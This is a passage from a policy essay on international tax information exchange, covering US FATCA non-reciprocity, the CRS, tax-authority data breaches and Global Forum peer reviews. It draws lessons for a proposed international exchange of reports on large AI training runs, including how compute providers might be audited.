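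Even the reciprocal version is lopsided. Under the Treasury's model text, the two sides exchange the following:

| Information | Partner to United States | United States to partner |
|---|---|---|
| Holder's name, address and taxpayer number | Yes | Yes |
| Year-end balance | Yes | No |
| Interest on bank deposits | Yes | Only for individuals who earn more than $10 a year |
| Dividends and other investment income | Yes | Only from US sources |
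| Gross proceeds of sales | Yes | No |
| People behind a shell company | Yes | No |

Suppose Claire Morel had put $300,000 into a savings account in Miami at 4 percent. Because France has a reciprocal agreement with the United States, it would receive her name and the $12,000 in interest for a full year, but not the balance. If her company, Blue Heron, held the same account, France would receive nothing, because the agreement does not cover deposits held by companies. France would also receive nothing if she used an American broker to buy only Japanese shares, which pay no US-source income. In both of these cases, France would have to request the information.

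The United States acknowledges this gap in the agreements themselves. Article 6 of the model text refers to "the need to achieve equivalent levels of reciprocal automatic information exchange" and commits the US government to pursue new regulations and support the necessary legislation. But only Congress can pass that legislation, and the text sets no deadline or penalty.

The Obama administration proposed full reciprocity, and Congress rejected it. Some agreements called for the two sides to consult before the end of 2016 about amending them in light of progress. The Tax Adviser (2016) reported that by the middle of that year Congress had not scheduled any action. The Biden administration included full reciprocity in its budget for 2023, again without result.

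Treasury officials told GAO that Congress would have to change the law, because a regulation alone could not require American institutions to collect information on partner countries' residents and report their balances, non-US income and sale proceeds. Institutions would also have to report on the foreign owners of certain passive companies.

### A refuge for foreign money?

Critics say that the United States has taken over the business it forced others to give up. A Bloomberg editorial, which Noked quotes, said the country was rapidly becoming "the new Switzerland". Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, a policy brief from the EU Tax Observatory, points out that the United States, the world's largest financial centre, is outside the CRS.

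The legal gap is beyond dispute, but nobody has established how much money is in the United States because of it. Noked lists this among the questions that Congress and the Treasury should investigate. Foreigners have many honest reasons to invest in America, but some people with money to hide have probably noticed that American banks report so little.

GAO's report makes the clearest case for the United States staying out of the CRS. GAO argued that joining would give the IRS no new information about Americans' accounts, while American banks would have to pay for new systems, at a cost GAO could not estimate. It also warned that if the CRS replaced FATCA, the IRS would lose information on Americans who live abroad, because the CRS reports account holders by tax residence rather than citizenship.

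Noked answers the last point well. The CRS lets each country's tax law define who is resident there, so the United States could define all its citizens as residents. The OECD's handbook says this would be consistent with the standard. Applying the CRS would cost American banks money, but many of them already apply it in their foreign branches, so the cost could be estimated. Banks may worry more about losing foreign customers who value the secrecy.

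GAO's first argument is harder to answer because it is true. The United States already gets the data it wants through FATCA, so joining would mostly benefit other countries. Noked objects that GAO ignored those countries' interests and the American promise of reciprocity. The criticism is fair, but it gives Congress little reason to act.

Other countries could give the United States a reason to join by copying FATCA and taxing payments to American banks, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions. None has done so. FATCA's 30 percent charge worked because foreign banks could not do without American investments, and few governments would expect to win a similar contest with the United States.

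### The position in 2026

The United States is still outside the CRS. The OECD's 2025 review mentions it in a note below the table of participants, and the note repeats the country's "political commitment" to reciprocity.

Switzerland has sought automatic data from the United States for more than a decade. Its banks report directly to the IRS under Model 2, but it receives no automatic data in return. In October 2014 the Swiss government approved a mandate to negotiate a reciprocal Model 1 agreement, and the two countries signed it on 27 June 2024, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *FATCA agreement* page. The agreement was to take effect in 2028 at the earliest. KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Swiss authorities moved that date to 1 January 2029.

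American policy on crypto-assets is more cooperative. Under the OECD's separate standard for these, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), crypto exchanges and similar firms report on their foreign customers. The U.S. Treasury lists the United States among the countries that issued a joint statement welcoming CARF. In 2025 a White House report recommended that the Treasury consider rules to implement it. The Treasury's proposal reached the White House for review that November, according to Forbes' *OFFSHORE CRYPTO* (2025).

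Progress has been slow since. Bloomberg Law's *Business Input on US Treasury Crypto Rules to Inform OECD Tweaks* (2026) reported that the OECD was still waiting for the rules in April 2026. TAINA's *67 Jurisdictions Commit to Implement the Crypto Asset Reporting Framework* reproduces an earlier list of commitments, in which the United States was to start in 2028. According to CryptoSlate, the 2026 list gives 2029, later than the other 75 jurisdictions on it.

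Self-interest may explain the difference. By joining CARF, the United States would receive data on Americans' crypto accounts abroad, as the accounting firm EY (2025) notes. FATCA was designed around banks, funds and insurers, so it is less certain to cover a foreign crypto exchange.

### If the absent country holds most of the chips

The tax exchange could work without the United States because nearly all the other large financial centres took part. An exchange of training-run reports would be much weaker without it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. The data set covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so these shares are rough. If they are about right, an exchange without the United States would miss three quarters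 of the capacity, and an exchange without either country would cover only a tenth.

The United States also has the means to start an exchange of training-run reports. American companies design most of the leading AI chips and run the largest cloud services, and Washington already decides which countries may buy the most advanced chips. It could make export licences depend on whether a country's compute providers report large training runs. Foreign providers need American chips much as foreign banks needed American investments, and their governments might prefer to reach an agreement with Washington, as they did with FATCA.

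The pressure would work differently, though, because FATCA's charge applies to every payment, whereas a refused export licence affects only the next purchase. Chips that a provider has already installed keep running. Washington could cut off access to American cloud services more quickly, but each time it threatened to, customers would have a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere, including in China.

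FATCA also shows that other governments should settle the terms of reciprocity before they sign. The model agreement did not oblige the United States to start sending data before its partner had to. Partners had no similar protection against receiving less than they sent, and they had little bargaining power left once their banks were reporting. In an exchange of training-run reports, they could insist that both sides send the same types of records and make their own reporting conditional on receiving them. Some would have more bargaining power than they had in finance, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips.

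The G20 may soon take up AI, as it once took up bank secrecy. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Of these, disclosure of risks is closest to training-run reports. American support in the G20 would help, but the United States also supported the CRS there, and Congress never gave it a basis in American law. A reporting duty would need that basis to bind American cloud companies.

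## The 2019 breach in Bulgaria and the confidentiality tests

Governments send each other bank data on the condition that the recipient keeps it secret. On 15 July 2019, less than two years after the first exchanges, Bulgarian media received a large set of files stolen from the National Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority.

According to Tax Notes, a news service for tax professionals, the intruder got into about 3 percent of the agency's databases. The files covered about 4 million living Bulgarians and 1.1 million dead ones, and the data at risk included names, addresses, identification numbers and tax returns. The law firm CMS puts the total higher, at 6,074,140 people, in a country of about 7 million. Bulgarian authorities charged two men who worked for a cybersecurity company in Sofia.

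The files also contained CRS data. Donal Godfrey, then acting head of the Global Forum, called the theft the first breach of such data and the most serious breach the Global Forum knew of. Belgium's finance ministry told Tax Notes that the thief had taken records on Belgians in Bulgaria who had accounts in Belgium and on Bulgarians in Belgium who had accounts in Bulgaria. Belgium had sent the first set of records, and the second would have come from Bulgaria's own banks. A tax authority therefore holds sensitive data about people abroad even if it only sends CRS data to other countries and receives none.

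### Cutting Bulgaria off, in one direction

The OECD (2019) announced on 30 August that the Global Forum had suspended all countries' obligation to send data to Bulgaria and assembled a team of security experts to examine the National Revenue Agency's systems on site. Belgium had already stopped its automatic exchanges with Bulgaria, and Germany had stopped sharing income tax and VAT data. Singapore also suspended part of its exchange, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures*.

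Switzerland took longer because Swiss law required the government to approve the suspension formally. The government did so on 20 September, ten days before the annual deadline, so Bulgaria did not receive the Swiss data for 2018. Exchange could resume only after Bulgaria solved the security problem and the Global Forum validated the solution, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019).

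Bulgaria kept sending data throughout. According to the OECD, it sent data to 60 partners in 2018, 65 in 2019 and 71 in 2020. Its tax agency also kept sending the tax reports of multinational companies without getting any back. In December 2019 the agency told companies that it would request such reports individually until the automatic exchange resumed, according to Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020).

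The Global Forum seems not to have announced when it let Bulgaria receive data again. It had apparently lifted the restriction by 2022, when the OECD reviewed Bulgaria and partners raised no concerns about the country's receipt of their data.

The suspension protected only data that partners had not yet sent. The agency still had to work out with its partners how to notify the people whose records had been stolen.

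The breach did not involve the Common Transmission System, which carries the files between countries. The system encrypts records on their way to the Bulgarian agency, but the agency has to decrypt them to use them. After that, their security depends on the agency's own network.

Bulgaria's data protection commission fined the agency EUR 2.55 million for inadequate security. The agency appealed, and a Sofia court dismissed the case because the limitation period had expired, CMS reports. Some of the people in the files sued the Bulgarian state for damages. Most of those cases stalled when the Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how far an authority is liable for a breach that criminals cause.

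### The test that Bulgaria had passed

Bulgaria could receive CRS data in the first place only because it had passed the Global Forum's confidentiality assessment. The assessment applies "Core Requirement 3", under which countries must keep exchanged information confidential, safeguard it properly and use it only as the exchange agreement allows. (Core Requirements 1 and 2 concern the collection and sending of data.) The OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment* divides it into three parts with nine sub-requirements:

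| Part | Subject | What the country or its tax authority must have |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Law | Secrecy and permitted use | Laws that allow access, disclosure and use only in specific, limited circumstances that match the exchange agreement |
| 3.2 Security | Overall management | A written security policy under senior managers, and a system for managing risks |
| | Staff | Background checks, regular training, and procedures for people who leave or change jobs |
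| | Buildings | Secure premises with controlled entry |
| | Computer systems | Protected computers and networks, with access only to what each person's job requires |
| | Handling of data | Rules for labelling, storing, sharing and destroying records |
| | Daily operations | Logs and alerts that detect unauthorised access, plans for incidents, and audits |
| 3.3 Enforcement | Penalties | Significant penalties for improper access, use or disclosure |
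| | Breaches | Procedures to investigate, repair the damage and notify other countries' authorities |

The security part follows the ISO/IEC 27000 series, a family of international standards for managing information security, though an equivalent framework is acceptable. The standards require an organisation to identify its own risks, choose safeguards to match and keep checking that they work, rather than meet one fixed level of protection. A tax authority can therefore meet the standard and still have a vulnerability that neither it nor the assessors have found.

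Information security experts from other member countries carry out the assessments with help from the Global Forum's secretariat. They assess a country before it first receives data and again once exchanges are under way. The OECD says a third round has since begun because technology and attackers' methods change quickly. If the experts find serious problems, the Global Forum can withhold or suspend the country's clearance to receive data until the country fixes them. Individual countries can also stop sending data under their own agreements, as Belgium did.

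The Global Forum publishes its reviews of countries' laws and reporting, but not its confidentiality assessments. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2024 Update* (2024) gives their confidential nature as the reason. The secrecy is partly justified, because a list of a tax authority's weaknesses would help a hacker. But outsiders cannot tell whether the assessors missed the weakness in Bulgaria or noticed it and accepted a promise to fix it. A bank customer also cannot find out how narrowly the country that receives her data passed.

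### Curaçao and Russia

Curaçao, a Caribbean island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, sent data to 78 partners in 2024 and to none in 2025. The OECD says in a note that Curaçao suspended its exchanges while it reviewed its confidentiality and data safeguards.

The OECD does not give a cause for the suspension, but ransomware hit Curaçao's tax office in July 2025, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Ransomware Attack Cripples Curaçao Tax Office* (2025). Ransomware is software that encrypts files and demands payment for restoring them. The office took one of its core systems offline. Curaçao Chronicle's *Ransomware Attack on Curaçao Tax Office Highlights Growing Cyber Risks* (2025) notes that a Dutch cybersecurity report on the attack did not indicate whether the attackers had obtained personal or financial data. The timing makes a connection with the suspension likely, though neither the OECD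 nor Curaçao seems to have confirmed one.

Banks in Curaçao still had to report, and Belastingdienst Curaçao's *Notice to Financial Institutions* (2026) reminded them to file their 2025 data by 31 March 2026. According to RegFollower, Singapore removed Curaçao from the list of countries whose residents its banks must report for 2025, but kept it on the list of participating jurisdictions.

Keeping Curaçao on the second list creates a temporary gap. Suppose Claire Morel, the French taxpayer with an account in Singapore, held her money through a professionally managed investment company in Curaçao. Because Curaçao still counts as a participating jurisdiction, her Singaporean bank would leave it to the company to report her. The company would report her to the Curaçao authority, but France would not receive the report until that authority resumed sending information.

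Other countries stopped sending data to Russia after it invaded Ukraine, for reasons unrelated to hacking. The EU's member states broke off automatic exchange, and the Swiss government did the same on 16 September 2022, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends exchange of tax-related information with Russia* (2022). Egypt Independent's *Switzerland suspends exchange of tax information with Russia as Ukraine war continues* reports that a Swiss spokesperson told CNN there was no guarantee against Russia using the information inappropriately, and called the suspension a way to protect taxpayers rather than a sanction. The spokesperson added that the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had reacted in the same way. Russia itself sent data to 69 partners in 2021, but from 2022 onwards the OECD's table shows only "No data", without an explanation.

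None of this explains why the OECD has no figures for what Russia *sent*. Elsewhere in the table, a zero or a dash marks a country that sent nothing, so "No data" may mean that the Global Forum no longer gets Russia's statistics. Russia kept the EU countries on its list of exchange partners until 31 December 2024, according to Delret's *Исключение государств ― членов Европейского союза из перечня стран* (2024), a Russian briefing for private clients.

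Bulgaria could repair its network and have the experts check the repairs. Russia's former partners distrusted the government itself, so better access controls would not have reassured them. Assessors can check that a country's law limits the use of foreign data, but they cannot guarantee that its government will obey that law during a war.

### Countries that send but do not receive

A country without clearance still has to send data to others. In 2022 Switzerland exchanged data with 101 countries, and 27 of them sent data without getting any back. According to the Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 101 countries on around 3.4 million financial accounts*, 14 of the 27 did not yet meet the confidentiality requirements and the other 13 had chosen not to receive data. Some financial centres have no income tax, so they would have no use for data on their residents' accounts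 abroad.

Ireland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain had the most partners in 2025, but each sent data to only 90 of the 116 jurisdictions that had joined the exchange. This suggests that about 25 were still receiving nothing from anyone, either by choice or because they had no clearance.

This arrangement is hard on poorer countries. A country that fails the test must make its banks identify foreign customers and must send the results to richer states, but it receives no information about its own residents' accounts in Zurich or London. It also has to pay for security specialists and new computer systems before the exchange brings in any extra tax. Developing countries that are not financial centres can at least choose when to join, so they can delay these costs until they are closer to qualifying.

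The Global Forum responds by helping countries pass. Ukraine's assessment began in 2019, and its last stage took place in December 2023. The State Tax Service of Ukraine received the Global Forum's approved report on 26 June 2024, and the CRS agreement took effect for the country two days later. The European Union supported the work through a programme for Ukraine's public finances. Most of the five years fell during the pandemic or the war, so Ukraine may not be typical, but its case shows that a country can wait a long time even with a lot of foreign support.

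A lower standard would get data to poorer countries sooner, but their own residents would bear most of the risk. Ghana, for example, receives records about people who live in Ghana, and criminals could use a leaked list of residents with money abroad to choose targets for extortion. But each year of delay costs Ghana tax it might have collected from those same people. Assistance is a good reply to the objection only if it arrives quickly, and it is hard to tell how long countries usually wait because the Global Forum's assessments are unpublished.

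### Two stolen logins in France

Wealthy countries have security problems too. In January 2026, somebody used a French official's stolen login to read part of the national register of all accounts at French banks. The official had access in order to share information between ministries, according to the French tax authority's *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires (FICOBA)* (DGFiP, 2026). IMI Daily's *French Tax Authority Confirms Two Data Thefts, 678,000 Income Records Exposed* reports that the breach exposed at least 1.2 million accounts.

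In June an intruder used a stolen identity to get into the French tax authority's systems. Staff noticed and cut off the access but missed the theft of data on 678,000 people. They learned its scale in August from a post on an internet forum, according to *French tax agency breach* (Stan, 2026). A later cybersecurity report attributed the breach to weak access controls, according to *Hack of French tax data base possible because of weak systems* (McCulloch, 2026). The Global Forum's requirements include both access controls and the detection of intruders.

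eSecurity Planet's *French Tax Authority Data Breach Exposes Information of 678,000 People* relays the French ministry's account of the stolen data, which lists incomes, tax rates, companies and property but does not mention CRS records. But the breached tax authority is the one that would receive Claire Morel's record from Singapore.

Some leaks come from insiders. IMI Daily also reports that prosecutors accused an official at a tax office near Paris of compiling profiles of cryptocurrency investors and selling them to criminals, who used the addresses for physical attacks.

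After the June breach became public, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asked the OECD for a temporary moratorium and an independent security audit of the CRS and its transmission system. Its letter, *Renewed security concerns relating to OECD bulk collection of data* (2026), lists attacks involving tax data in Australia, Indonesia, Chile and other countries, and in it the firm complains that the OECD has refused to engage with such warnings for a decade. The firm has campaigned against the CRS for years, but an independent audit would be a reasonable response to the breaches. The case for a moratorium is weaker, because it would not have protected the French bank register, which France keeps for its own purposes, and it would leave tax authorities relying mainly on requests for information.

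After the Bulgarian breach, John Harrington, a lawyer at Dentons, told Tax Notes that the real question was whether tax authorities collect and transmit too much, since they end up with a great deal of data that they cannot use but hackers can. In 2023 the OECD instead added fields to each record, which probably makes a stolen record more useful to a thief.

### If the intruder is a foreign intelligence service

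Training-run reports would attract more capable attackers than tax records usually do. The thieves in Bulgaria and France made their stolen data public or boasted about it, which is how the authorities learned how much they had lost. A foreign intelligence service would keep quiet. It could also spend years on one target, recruit an employee or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. If it copied an authority's training-run reports, the authority might never find out, and its partners would have no reason to suspend exchanges with it.

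The Global Forum's standard was not designed to keep out such an attacker, but it could be adapted. It already requires safeguards that match the risks, so the members of a training-run exchange could name hostile intelligence services as a risk and have assessors try to break into their systems. Training-run reports would also be easier to protect than tax records. Tax officials need to search millions of records, so the data has to be on a network that many employees can use. There would be far fewer training-run reports, so a small team of vetted officials could read them on computers with no connection to the internet.

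How much would a leaked report reveal? Suppose a Canadian developer rents 30,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre for 100 days, and the report gives the company's name, the number and type of chips, the location and the dates. A competitor could work out that the run used around 10²⁶ FLOP, and so roughly how large a model to expect. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it could also estimate the bill:

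30,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $2 = $144 million

A spy who obtained the report would learn which building to target. The model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, are stored there at least while the run lasts, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Nobody could rebuild the model from the report alone, because it would not contain the developer's code, its training data or the model itself.

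Some of this information would lose its value once the developer released the model. Under the CRS timetable, the recipient would get the report between nine and 21 months after the run ended, when much of it might be out of date. A government that wanted to supervise the developer would need the report sooner, when its contents would still be valuable to a thief.

The risk also grows with the number of copies. Assume, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1 percent chance per year of a serious breach, independently of the others. If 90 countries hold the same report, the chance that at least one of them has a breach within a year is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 percent, compared with 1 percent if only the developer's home country receives it. The tax exchange limits this risk by sending each record only to the countries where the account holder, or the person behind a shell company, is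 resident.

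## What the Global Forum's peer reviews check and find

The Global Forum's peer reviews concern the data a country sends rather than the data it receives, which the confidentiality tests cover. French officials cannot inspect Harbour Bank, so they depend on the Singaporean authority, IRAS, to check that the bank reports customers like Claire Morel. France can learn from the peer reviews whether Singapore has the laws to do this and whether it uses them.

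### Who reviews whom

The Global Forum began by reviewing countries' laws. Under the terms of reference in the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2022* (2022), a country needs legislation that makes all reporting institutions follow the CRS procedures. It also needs agreements that let it send the data abroad. The Global Forum rates this legal framework "In Place", "In Place But Needs Improvement" or "Not In Place". It published the first results in 2020, for the 99 jurisdictions that had committed to start exchanging in 2017 or 2018, and has updated them every year since.

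In 2022 the Global Forum published its first ratings of how the same 99 countries applied the standard in practice. Each country received a rating of "On Track", "Partially Compliant" or "Non-Compliant". The reviewers mainly looked at whether the tax authority had a working system for checking its banks, funds and insurers. RegFollower notes that these first reviews were desk-based, so the reviewers did not visit the countries.

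A second round of reviews, which began in 2023, does include visits. Two assessors, drawn from a pool of 81 officials from 45 jurisdictions, spend several days in the country with a member of the Global Forum's secretariat. They meet tax officials, financial regulators and representatives of the banks, insurers, trustees and fund managers that have to report. Each year the country's exchange partners also comment on the data they received from it. By late 2025 assessors had made 91 of the 99 visits.

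The assessors present their findings to a group of 30 Global Forum members but do not decide the rating. The group hears from the country under review and approves an interim report with a provisional rating. The interim report stays internal, and the country can use it to fix problems before the assessors update their findings. The group then approves the final version, and all participating jurisdictions adopt it.

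The Global Forum planned to publish the final reports by the end of 2026. They seem not to have appeared by 22 November, when they were missing from Orbitax's *OECD Tax News*, a running list of the OECD's tax announcements. The latest public ratings therefore mostly describe 2022.

A bad rating carries no fine. The Global Forum publishes the rating, recommends changes and offers help. Since 2023 it has offered every Non-Compliant jurisdiction help building a system for checking its institutions. Other governments can respond more harshly. The EU's blacklist names countries that broke their tax commitments or refused to make any, according to the Council of the EU's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* (2025). But the list covers only countries outside the EU, so it cannot include Croatia, an EU member that the Global Forum rated Non-Compliant.

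### Good laws, weaker practice

By late 2025, 114 of 118 jurisdictions (97 percent) had laws and agreements fully or substantially in place. Of the other four, Jordan and Montenegro had no CRS law, and the laws of Kazakhstan and the Maldives had serious gaps.

Many of the 114 reached that result only after correcting their laws. The Global Forum has made 966 recommendations on countries' laws, and countries have dealt with 735 of them. The most common fault among the remaining 231 is exempting institutions or accounts that the CRS does not allow countries to exempt. Some countries cannot punish customers who falsely certify to a bank where they live. Others summarised the CRS definitions in their laws and left out details that the definitions need to work.

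The results for practice are weaker. Of 108 jurisdictions, 68 (63 percent) were On Track, 19 (18 percent) were Partially Compliant and 21 (19 percent) were Non-Compliant. The OECD lists both results for each jurisdiction, and a count of that list gives the following:

| Law in 2025 | On Track | Partially Compliant | Non-Compliant | No rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Place | 51 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 73 |
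| Needs Improvement | 17 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 41 |
| Not In Place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 68 | 19 | 21 | 10 | 118 |

Comparing 97 percent with 63 percent exaggerates the gap, because the 97 percent includes 41 jurisdictions whose laws need improvement. Only 73 of the 118 (62 percent) have complete laws. Complete laws seem to help in practice, but they are clearly not enough. Among jurisdictions rated for practice, 21 of the 72 with complete laws (29 percent) fell short, compared with 18 of the 35 whose laws need improvement (51 percent).

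Most of the practice ratings in the table are also three years older than the legal ones. Six of the 21 Non-Compliant jurisdictions have since fixed the gaps in their legal powers that led to the rating, so some of the ten in the top row may have had worse laws when reviewers assessed their practice.

Countries usually still receive data from a jurisdiction rated "Non-Compliant". Eight of the 21, including the Bahamas, Belize and Croatia, were On Track for the exchange itself. They sent their files properly but had no complete system for checking what the banks had put in them. In many of the weaker jurisdictions, officials had compared lists of licensed firms with the returns they received to see who had failed to file, but had done little to find out whether the returns were right. A bank that overlooked half its foreign customers would have passed such a check, and its file would have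 looked normal to the tax authority that received it.

Most of the countries rated Partially Compliant had credible plans but had only begun to carry them out. For example, their officials might check the reports for anomalies but not yet visit banks to read the documents behind them.

### Inside an audit

The OECD describes how one unnamed jurisdiction audits its institutions. Auditors following roughly the same steps at Harbour Bank would first interview its compliance staff and read its written procedures. They would then obtain an electronic list of all the bank's accounts, with some details about each holder, pick a representative sample, and read the underlying documents for every account in it. They would notice, for instance, if the bank had accepted Morel's claim to live in Dubai despite her address in Lyon. Finally, they would write a report listing what the bank must fix.

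In several such audits, officials found accounts that the institution should have reported but had not. Some accounts lacked self-certifications. For many more, the institution had the form but had not checked whether it was plausible. An audit like this would still miss a false statement that matches the customer's papers.

The jurisdictions in the second round have reported the following work since 2022:

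- more than 100,000 questionnaires sent to institutions
- reviews of the written procedures of more than 35,000 institutions
- more than 2,400 comprehensive reviews, covering over 20,000 institutions (one review can cover many trusts that share a trustee)

Through these checks, authorities identified around 700 institutions that were substantially failing to comply, along with about 1.9 million misreported or unreported accounts in 2022 and 1.8 million in 2023. Institutions reported 139 million accounts in 2021, so 1.9 million would be about 1.4 percent of that year's total. That percentage is not an error rate, because authorities concentrate on the institutions they consider riskiest, which inflates it, and nobody has audited most of the others, so some errors are probably missing from the count. The total also combines missing accounts with accounts that have a wrong detail. Countries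 say their compliance work helped bring in around 500,000 accounts in 2022 that would otherwise have gone unreported.

The fall in "undocumented" accounts, those for which the institution has no indication of where the holder lives, also overstates the improvement. The number fell 70 percent, from 1,033,899 in 2020 to 310,690 in the latest data, but part of the drop came from institutions learning what the term means. Many had applied it to any account without a self-certification, a misunderstanding the OECD acknowledges.

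I would be more reassured by evidence from the receiving end.

A large majority of jurisdictions say they have become better at matching incoming records to their own taxpayers. Three-quarters have seen institutions collect more taxpayer numbers, and nearly all records now include a date of birth.

In the early years, most authorities had institutions correct their errors without penalizing them. They now impose penalties more readily, and the jurisdictions in the second round have reported over 4,400 so far, for faults ranging from late filing to poor due diligence. That is an average of fewer than 50 per jurisdiction visited, though a single penalty can be large. Romania charges EUR 400 to 1,000 for each account reported late or inaccurately, according to International Tax Review's *Automatic exchange of financial account information*, so a bank that filed 500 accounts late would owe between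 EUR 200,000 and EUR 500,000.

### How far to trust the ratings

Officials who review another country have a reason to be lenient, because its officials may one day review theirs. Antigua News Room's *Antigua and Barbuda Rated ‘Largely Compliant’* reports that, of the 129 jurisdictions with full reviews on the older standard for exchange on request, 90 percent are rated Compliant or Largely Compliant. Ratings this high could mean that reviewers are lenient or that most countries follow the standard.

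The CRS ratings are harsher. Antigua and Barbuda, which is Largely Compliant on requests, is Non-Compliant on CRS practice, as are Chile and Costa Rica, both OECD members. These ratings suggest that reviewers aren't simply protecting their colleagues, though they may be lenient in smaller ways. France and Barbados, for instance, were only Partially Compliant in sending data but were still rated On Track overall. Countries can also fix problems between the interim and final reports, which gives them a reason to act quickly but means the public may never learn what assessors found on their first visit.

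The Global Forum defends its use of peer input by arguing that peers know things nobody else does. The OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) makes this argument for exchange on request, where 53 members supplied more than 800 comments on the countries under monitoring. The argument is strong there because a country that asks for a bank statement knows whether it received one. It is weaker for automatic exchange. France, for example, can tell Singapore that taxpayer numbers are missing from a file, but it cannot report that an account is missing if it never knew the account existed.

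Ratings also come late and go out of date. The first ratings of CRS practice came five years after the first exchanges, and the results of the visits will come about nine years after. According to the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026), Gabon was Compliant on the availability of banking and accounting information under the standard for requests in 2016, but only Partially Compliant in 2026. A partner that relied on the old rating could have been wrong for years. The Global Forum tries to limit this by reassessing some countries' CRS laws every year, including 19 in the 2025 update. On the request standard, it also follows up more closely when a country has made no material progress on a recommendation for over three years.

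The hardest problem is finding institutions that the tax authority does not know about. The OECD's *AEOI terms of reference* (AEOI stands for automatic exchange of information) set the goal that *all* reporting institutions carry out the checks. Banks and insurers need licences, so officials can find them on a regulator's list. But an investment company managed by another firm may not need one, even though the CRS counts it as a financial institution.

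Authorities look for such companies indirectly. One jurisdiction's company registrar added CRS questions to a form that companies already had to file, and now makes likely investment companies confirm their status. Other jurisdictions obtain full client lists from fund administrators and trustees and examine some of the clients. About 80 percent of jurisdictions require reporting institutions to register in some form, and 64 percent, including Singapore, require nil returns.

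The number of institutions that report accounts has risen by 33 percent since 2021. The OECD attributes part of the rise to this work, which suggests that authorities had been missing many institutions. Nobody knows how many they still miss, because each of these methods starts from a register or a client list and misses any company that is on none of them. An independent total of foreign-held accounts would help, but none exists. The statistics Johannesen and Zucman used come closest, but they cover only bank deposits.

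### Auditing compute providers

Authorities in a training-run exchange would have far fewer firms to audit than tax authorities do. Probably only a few dozen companies in the world can rent out the 30,000 or so advanced chips that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. An authority could examine each of its providers every year, while tax authorities have to choose which of thousands of institutions to examine. A lower threshold, meant to catch developers who split a run between providers, would add firms, but the total would still be far smaller than in finance.

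The audit could follow the tax model. Officials would obtain a list of every customer above a certain number of chip-hours, pick a sample, and compare those customers' bills and technical logs with what the provider had reported. They would also check how the provider had established who each customer was.

Officials would need a second source to find providers that never registered. This is easier for AI than for finance, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and know where they shipped them, while bank accounts have no manufacturer to keep such records. Suppose sales records put 200,000 chips in a country, and its registered providers and developers account for 170,000. The other 30,000 could carry out one 10²⁶ FLOP run every 100 days. Some may be broken, in storage or resold abroad, but officials would at least know to look for them. The government under review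 also has little control over the chip makers' records, so foreign assessors could use them to test its figures.

Electricity use provides another check. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the missing chips would draw 42 megawatts when running, and a grid operator would know which sites use that much. But the operator would need further evidence to tell an AI data centre from a Bitcoin mine or a factory, and might not detect a site with its own generators. Smuggling would also weaken the comparison with sales records, because the records would place smuggled chips in the wrong country.

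Auditors can use chip counts and power bills to find an undeclared data centre, but these records give little information about what a declared one is computing. If a registered provider described a large training run as ordinary chatbot traffic, every chip would be accounted for and the electricity use might look normal. Auditors would have to find the run in the provider's technical logs, where detecting deliberate evasion is still an open problem.

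## What happened to hidden wealth after the exchange began

People keep about as much money offshore, relative to the size of the world economy, as they did before the exchange began, but they seem to hide much less of it from their tax authorities. An account in Switzerland or Singapore is usually legal if the owner declares the income, so a tax haven can hold as much money as before even if its customers stop evading tax.

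### Estimating the wealth offshore

*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that households held about $13 trillion in foreign financial centres in 2023. The paper comes from the EU Tax Observatory, a research group at the Paris School of Economics. No statistics record this wealth directly, so the researchers inferred most of it from a mismatch in countries' investment statistics.

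Suppose Claire Morel, the invented French taxpayer, owned $100,000 of American shares through a Swiss bank. American statisticians would record the shares as foreign-owned. French statisticians would miss them because they survey French institutions, and Swiss statisticians would leave them out because Morel does not live in Switzerland. The world's recorded liabilities would then exceed its recorded assets by $100,000. Faye and colleagues added up such gaps, corrected for known causes such as unreported Chinese state holdings, and added an estimate for bank deposits. The corrections are large (one for the Cayman Islands is $1.3 trillion), so the estimated trend in hidden wealth is more reliable than the estimated level.

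Offshore wealth, estimated by this method, has stayed at around 10 percent of world GDP, or 7 percent of households' financial wealth, since 2001. But the share managed in Switzerland has fallen from almost half before the 2008 financial crisis to 22 percent today, while the share managed in Asian centres has grown from 19 to 37 percent since 2001.

Faye and colleagues cite estimates that owners failed to report 90 to 95 percent of offshore wealth in 2007–08. Nobody has measured the worldwide share since the reform. Parrinello presents a scenario in which untaxed offshore wealth fell by two-thirds, which would leave roughly 30 percent undeclared. That scenario applies a result from Denmark to the whole world.

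### Deposits in tax havens

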